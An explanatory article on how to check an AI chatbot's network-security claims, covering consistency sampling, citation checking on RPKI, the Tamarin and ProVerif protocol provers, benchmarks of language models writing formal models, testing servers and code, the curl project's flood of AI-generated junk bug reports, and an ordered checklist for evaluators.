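Suppose a model says in seven out of ten sessions that every TLS 1.3 mode has forward secrecy, and in the other three correctly mentions the psk_ke exception. If training rewards the model's most common answer, the model could end up giving the wrong answer in all ten sessions. That would remove the disagreement between sessions, which was the only sign of an error. If the majority had been right, the same training would have removed three errors.

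The conflict-repair system described earlier, which revised finished answers rather than training the model, also made answers much more consistent but hardly more accurate. Ding suggests that ordinary training after the initial phase may have a similar effect, by concentrating a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. This would fit the results for GPT-4.1, but Ding's experiments don't identify the cause.

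Such training would also make a pass less informative. In the earlier example, suppose it raised the pass rate for false claims from 30% to 60% and left the rate for true claims at 90%. A claim that passed one probe would then have a 60% chance of being true (90/150), down from 75%.

### The reply from defenders of consistency tests

Defenders of these tests can accept all this because their main argument is about failures. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, whereas agreement proves very little. In the illustrative numbers, 10 of the 100 true claims and 70 of the 100 false ones fail one probe, so a claim that fails has only a 12.5% chance (10/80) of being true. Stable misconceptions never fail, so they make a pass less informative without changing what a failure shows.

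Agreement between answers is still some evidence that they are correct. In Ding's study, it correlated positively with correctness for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, though the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. It was more useful for reducing the number of samples. Stopping once the answers agreed took 60% fewer samples on average than taking all 50, and led to no more errors.

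It is unclear whether agreement will become a better guide as models improve. Wu and colleagues found that C3 tracked correctness more closely in larger Llama and Mistral models, but in Ding's study simple repetition tracked it less closely for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini. The findings are hard to compare because C3 changes the context, which Ding's participants did not do, and the studies used different models and questions.

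An evaluator can use agreement between answers to decide when to stop asking, and contradictions to decide what to look up. If two answers contradict each other about resumed sessions, the evaluator can read only the standard's section on pre-shared keys instead of all 137 pages.

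## Checking the claim against standards, proofs and running code

Standards, formal proofs and tests of the running software all give the evaluator evidence that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. They test different things, so a claim can pass one check and fail another. For example, a TLS 1.3 connection with a new Diffie-Hellman exchange has forward secrecy according to the standard, but a server that writes its session keys to a log file does not provide it.

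### Following a citation

Checking whether a cited document exists takes a minute. Finding the passage and seeing whether it supports the claim takes longer, and comparing the conditions in the passage with those in the claim takes longer still.

Invented references can get past experts. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 of them in just over 50 papers that reviewers had accepted for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Real references that don't support the text are harder to spot. In a 2025 Stanford study, SourceCheckup, a program that compares medical answers with the web pages they cite, found no support for about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search turned on. GPT-4o is an old model and the questions were medical, so the rate for current models on security questions could be quite different.

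The claim from the April trial that RPKI prevents route hijacking illustrates the later steps. Kumar and colleagues asked the chatbot for research on RPKI's effectiveness, and it named only RFC 6811, a real document that defines a check but doesn't measure how well that check works in practice.

*BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) defines how a router checks a route's origin, the network that a block of internet addresses belongs to. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network that passes a route on adds its own number to the front of the path, so the origin is the last number. The router compares the origin with RPKI's signed records. Suppose a record allows only network 64500 to announce a block, and the attacker runs network 64510.

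| Announcement | Path | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The rightful network announces its block | 64500 | Valid |
| The attacker claims to be the origin | 64510 | Invalid |
| The attacker claims to be a neighbour of the origin | 64510, 64500 | Valid |
| The attacker announces a different block, which has no record | 64510 | Not found |

In the third row, the attacker has no connection to network 64500, but the origin is correct, so the announcement passes. Any network that prefers this route sends its traffic to the attacker. The claim is therefore false as worded, and the cited document is enough to show it. Mohapatra and colleagues say their mechanism only partially meets the need to validate a route's origin.

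Network engineers discussed the same gap in a 2019 mailing-list thread about the operators' guide to origin validation. One participant took a warning in the guide to mean that the method generally protects only against configuration mistakes, because an attacker can easily pretend to be another network. Montgomery (2019), in *BCP for Origin validation (RFC7115)*, replied that networks can also check the path, either by having routers sign it cryptographically or by filtering out paths that aren't feasible. The chatbot may have confused RPKI with path signing when it first answered in the trial that the origin signs the path.

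The conditions still need checking. The header of RFC 6811 lists two later documents that update it. One of them, *Clarifications to BGP Origin Validation Based on Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Bush, 2018), specifies that a router must not act on the result of the check unless its operator has configured it to. So a router can mark a route as invalid and still use it. An accurate version of the claim would be that a network configured to reject invalid routes will not accept a route whose origin conflicts with a signed record.

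Even if newer additions count as part of RPKI, "prevents" is too strong. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2024), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, propose storing records in RPKI that list each network's providers, so that routers can recognise improbable paths. But they say this would protect against hijacks with a forged origin only "to some degree".

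The chatbot's last reply was correct about the path and cited RFC 6811 as stating this explicitly. An evaluator should find the statement in the document before repeating the citation, because a model can cite an invented source for a true conclusion. Recording the passage, edition and conditions for each citation lets a second person repeat the check.

### What a protocol prover takes in and returns

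A standard sets out what each participant must do, but a reader can easily miss an attack that combines several sessions, as Lowe's does. The programs Tamarin and ProVerif search for such attacks once the user supplies the protocol's rules, the attacker's powers and the property to check.

Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* how this works in Tamarin. Each rule lists what a participant needs for a step, what the step produces, and which events it records. In one example, a client needs a new random key and the server's public key. It produces a message containing the random key, encrypted for the server, and records that a session key now exists.

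The standard attacker, named Dolev-Yao after the two researchers who proposed it, controls the whole network. It can read, block, change and invent messages, but it can't break the encryption. Tamarin treats encryption as an equation:

adec(aenc(m, pk(sk)), sk) = m

Decrypting with the secret key sk recovers a message m encrypted with the matching public key pk(sk), and the attacker has no other way to get m from the ciphertext. Any other attacker ability, such as stealing a key, needs its own rule.

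The property is a logical formula about the recorded events. For the TLS example, a simple version of forward secrecy could be:

SessionKey(S, k) at time i, and K(k) at time j ⇒ Reveal(S) at some time r, with r < i

K(k) means the attacker knows k, and Reveal(S) means the long-lived key of server S has leaked. Under the formula, the attacker can learn a session key only if the leak came before the session. The formula has to hold for every server, key and run.

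To check that an attacker can't learn a key without an earlier leak, Tamarin searches for a run in which the attacker does. If every line of search ends in a contradiction, Tamarin has proved the property. If it finds such a run, it returns the run as an attack that a person can follow step by step. Tamarin doesn't limit the number of sessions, and no program can solve every problem of this kind, so the search may never end. Users then have to help Tamarin or simplify the model, which can make the model less faithful to the protocol. Cosler and colleagues report that large protocols can take months.

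ProVerif takes similar inputs and converts them into logical clauses. It then reports that the property is true, that it is false, or that it cannot be proved. The last result can happen because the conversion simplifies the protocol and may allow attacks that the real protocol doesn't.

The psk_ke mode shows how much Tamarin's result depends on its inputs. If the model contains a rule that lets the pre-shared key leak, and the formula refers to that key instead of the server's, Tamarin should find the attack on recorded sessions described earlier. If the modeller leaves out the leak rule, Tamarin should prove secrecy, even though the protocol is the same.

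A proof can also be valid but uninformative. If an error in the rules prevents the handshake from finishing, no session key exists, so any statement about all session keys is trivially true. Users guard against this by having Tamarin find at least one normal, complete run.

### Language models as modellers

Few people who ask a chatbot about TLS can write such a model themselves, so researchers are testing whether language models can write one from a description in ordinary English.

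*CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 700 formal models for seven tools, including Tamarin and ProVerif. Nine language models had to explain the formal models, fill in missing parts, repair errors, translate between tools, and write complete formal models from descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 48.7 out of 100.

Writing a model from a description was much harder than explaining an existing one. Only 15% of the files Claude wrote ran in the intended tool, and 62% of those led to the correct verdict on whether the scheme was secure, which is about nine correct verdicts per 100 attempts. The 62% is unimpressive because 415 of the 700 reference schemes are secure, so always answering "secure" would be right for 59% of the full collection.

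A correct verdict can also come from a wrong model. The main scoring counts a scheme as insecure if any of its security goals fails. When the researchers checked each goal separately, the accuracy of Claude's Tamarin models dropped by about 23 percentage points.

Two of the recorded failures would have misled an evaluator who saw only the tool's verdict, but in opposite ways. While translating an authentication protocol, DeepSeek-R1 left out the steps for receiving messages and the properties to check, and the tool reported an insecure scheme as safe. Grok-3 added a step that published the secret key, which allowed an attack that isn't possible on the real protocol.

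Most of the tested models are now old. The researchers later added GPT-5.1, which scored 39.2, beating GPT-4o's 35.0 but not the older Claude. On a tenth of the data, including three examples in the prompt also raised the average share of runnable generated files from 6.6% to 24.9%.

#### Letting the prover guide the drafting

*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among three agents, each a language model with its own instructions and access to Tamarin. One writes the protocol rules and another writes the properties. The third uses Tamarin's results to assign fixes to the other two. After each new rule, Tamarin checks that an honest run can still take place, so an error shows up near the step that caused it.

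The researchers wrote descriptions of ten protocols and made 139 variants, 101 with harmless changes and 38 with a planted flaw. They compared MASTA with three general coding agents that checked their own work. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| System and language model | Message steps match the reference | Properties match | Tamarin's results match | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.829 | 0.699 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
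| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 0.724 | 0.643 | 0.594 | 0.753 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 0.615 | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.961 |
| OpenCode (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.762 | 0.430 | 0.526 | 0.866 |

The perfect score in the last column may overstate how many flaws MASTA found. A flaw counted as found if Tamarin refuted a property that the flaw should break, but a modelling error could cause the same refutation. For the harmless variants, the researchers measured only whether the changed message steps appeared in the model, so the scores don't show how often MASTA would report an attack on a secure variant.

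The scores in the third column are low partly because they include a penalty for proofs much shorter than the reference proof, since such proofs may be empty. Even so, none of the four systems comes close to reproducing the reference results.

When Xiao and colleagues removed the third agent in a test on five protocols, none of the properties matched and the system found no planted flaws. With the agent, a task took 21 minutes on average. But the researchers chose protocols that Tamarin could check automatically within ten minutes, so larger ones will take longer. Some of the protocols are well known, and the language models' training data may have included published Tamarin models of them.

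### A proof about the wrong protocol

A prover checks the formal model it receives, but someone still has to check that this model describes the right protocol. In *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a language model fill in a form that a person can review before any formal code exists. The form lists the messages, the keys, the checks each side makes, the ways a key may leak and the properties to prove. Where possible, the language model also includes the sentence from the protocol description that supports each entry.

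A complete form can have more than 100 entries, so the system ranks them for review:

priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact

All the values run from 0 to 1. An entry that is supported by a direct quotation and doesn't conflict with other entries gets priority 0. An entry with no textual support gets priority 1 if an error in it could make the whole result meaningless. After the review, the system turns the form into code for Tamarin.

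One test used KEMTLS, a proposed variant of the TLS handshake. According to the description, the server sends its certificate in the same "flight", or batch of messages, as its first reply. The language model combined the two into one unencrypted message, although the certificate should be encrypted. The contents of that message got high evidence scores because every part appeared in the description, but the system flagged related checks that had no support in the text. After a reviewer separated the two messages, the Tamarin prover returned the expected results for all five properties.

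The researchers tried the system on 18 protocols. Tamarin accepted all 18 models based on GPT-5.5's forms and all 18 based on DeepSeek V4 Pro's. It returned the expected results for 14 of the GPT-5.5 models but only 9 of the DeepSeek models. Reviewers made an average of 0.7 corrections to each GPT-5.5 form and 72 to each DeepSeek form.

A comparison with models written by experts suggests that the problem is further from solved than GPT-5.5's low number of corrections implies. The average F1 score, which measures overlap and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.71 for keys and other starting values, 0.66 for cryptographic operations, 0.56 for messages and 0.48 for the checks a participant makes before accepting a value. Some of the differences were serious, although a difference isn't always an error, since two correct models can have different structures.

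In the model of EDHOC, a key exchange for small devices, a single process played both sides. It wrote the reply and then verified its own signature without receiving a message from the network in between, so a network attacker could not interfere at that point. The model of SSH, a remote login protocol, left out the steps in which the user proves their identity. Both protocols are among the 14 successes because Tamarin returned the expected results.

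Another generated model had exactly the right messages but omitted repeated sessions and the rule for leaking long-lived keys. A proof of secrecy in such a model can't support a claim of forward secrecy.

Someone who receives a proof in support of a chatbot's claim can check a good deal without reading the proof itself. They can ask:

- Which mode and version of the protocol does the model cover?
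- Which keys can leak, and when?
- Can users be dishonest and have several sessions open at once?
- Does the formula express the claim, or something weaker?
- Has the tool found a complete honest run?

A language model can explain the rules and the formula in plain English, one of the easier tasks in CrypFormBench. It is better to do this in a fresh session without mentioning the claim, so that the model doesn't read the desired property into the formula.

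The method also works for some claims about everyday systems. Li, Cai and colleagues modelled GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and publishes software. A rule that accepts a build product only from the run that triggered the deployment stops an attacker from swapping in one from another run. But the triggering run may come from an outsider's copy of the project. Tamarin found that attack and showed that also checking the project and branch blocks it. It also confirmed that a legitimate deployment can still go through, so the stricter rule doesn't block attacks by rejecting everything.

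### From the model to the program

Even a faithful model of a protocol does not show that the software follows it. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson (2026), in *AutoTam*, narrow this gap by deriving the model and the software from one source. The developer writes the protocol in a special language, which AutoTam can run directly and also translate into a Tamarin model. They prove that when Tamarin verifies a property of every run in the model, the property also holds when the program runs, under the usual assumptions about cryptography.

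They used AutoTam to implement WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol, and their version can communicate with existing ones. A separate analysis of how the program handles arbitrary network input ruled out most types of memory error. The guarantee doesn't help an evaluator whose server runs ordinary TLS software, because it covers only programs written in AutoTam's language.

An evaluator can check claims about existing software by testing it. To find out whether a server permits psk_ke, the evaluator can connect once, obtain a resumption ticket, and reconnect with a client that offers only that mode. If the server resumes the session, it accepts connections without forward secrecy. If it requires a full handshake, it has refused the mode in this test. The evaluator should first try the client on a test server known to allow psk_ke, since a faulty client would produce the same result.

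This answer could not have come from the standard or a proof, because it depends on the server's software and settings. It is valid only until someone changes them.

### Flawed code and its repaired twin

Claims that code is safe or vulnerable also need testing because a model may recognise code that looks dangerous but fail to determine whether it is. Suppose a function copies n bytes into a 16-byte buffer. The function is vulnerable if an attacker can choose n, and adding a line that rejects any n above 16 fixes it. A model that calls both versions vulnerable has flagged the copying without accounting for the check.

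PrimeVul, a 2024 collection of real vulnerabilities, includes pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both versions correctly. Calling everything vulnerable gives 50% accuracy on the individual functions but solves no pairs, and guessing at random solves 25% of them. GPT-4 solved about 13%, and it most often failed by calling both versions vulnerable.

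Language models have since become far better at finding vulnerabilities, so that figure is out of date. An evaluator can still use the design to check a chatbot's verdict on a function. They can submit the original and a repaired version in separate fresh sessions, with the same question, and disregard the verdict if it is the same for both.

A reproducible test is stronger evidence than either verdict. It consists of the exact software version, build settings, input, and expected and actual results. For the copying function, the evaluator can compile both versions with a tool that stops the program at the first invalid memory access, then give each one 17 bytes. If the tool stops the original and the repaired version rejects the input, the vulnerability is real. Anyone can repeat the test without trusting the chatbot, but should run code from a chatbot only on an isolated machine.

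One working attack refutes the claim that a program is safe, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove it, because the next one might succeed.

#### The curl project

Untested claims have caused trouble for the developers of curl, a free data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. In 2019 they began paying rewards for reports of vulnerabilities. Language models later made it easy to write reports that looked professional but described no real vulnerability. One report in 2025 described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code but relied on a function that didn't exist.

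A volunteer may need hours to refute a report that took a minute to generate. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI-written junk, and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to describe a real vulnerability. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports to remove the incentive to submit junk.

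AI tools have also helped curl. In autumn 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the developers a long list of possible faults found with AI-based analysis tools. This led them to fix about 50 bugs, most of which were not security holes. Whether a report involved AI is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject it. Requiring reporters to supply a test that fails on the current version would have filtered out the report about the missing function before anyone had to study its argument.

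### An order of work

Asking another question takes almost no time, opening a standard takes minutes, and building a new formal model may take a specialist weeks. The steps below start with the quickest.

1. Write out the claim with its property, attacker and conditions. If the model's answer leaves one of them open, ask.
2. Ask in a few fresh sessions whether the claim is true, then ask in which modes or configurations it fails. A possible counterexample goes straight to step 3.
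3. Open the cited documents, starting with any passage on which the answers disagree. If a mistake would be costly, do this even when all the answers agree.
4. If the claim is about a particular server, product or piece of code, run a test on it, along with a control that should give the opposite result.
5. If the claim is about every run of a protocol, look for a published proof and compare its version, attacker and property with those in the claim. For TLS 1.3, researchers published a Tamarin analysis in 2017, a year before the final standard, so the comparison has to include later changes.
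6. If no proof exists and the stakes justify the cost, have a language model draft a formal model and a specialist review it before anyone relies on the result.

The evaluator can stop as soon as a confirmed counterexample refutes the claim. Someone setting up a personal website will rarely need to go beyond step 4. A company that has designed its own way to resume sessions has no public standard or published proof to check, so it should plan for step 6 from the beginning.
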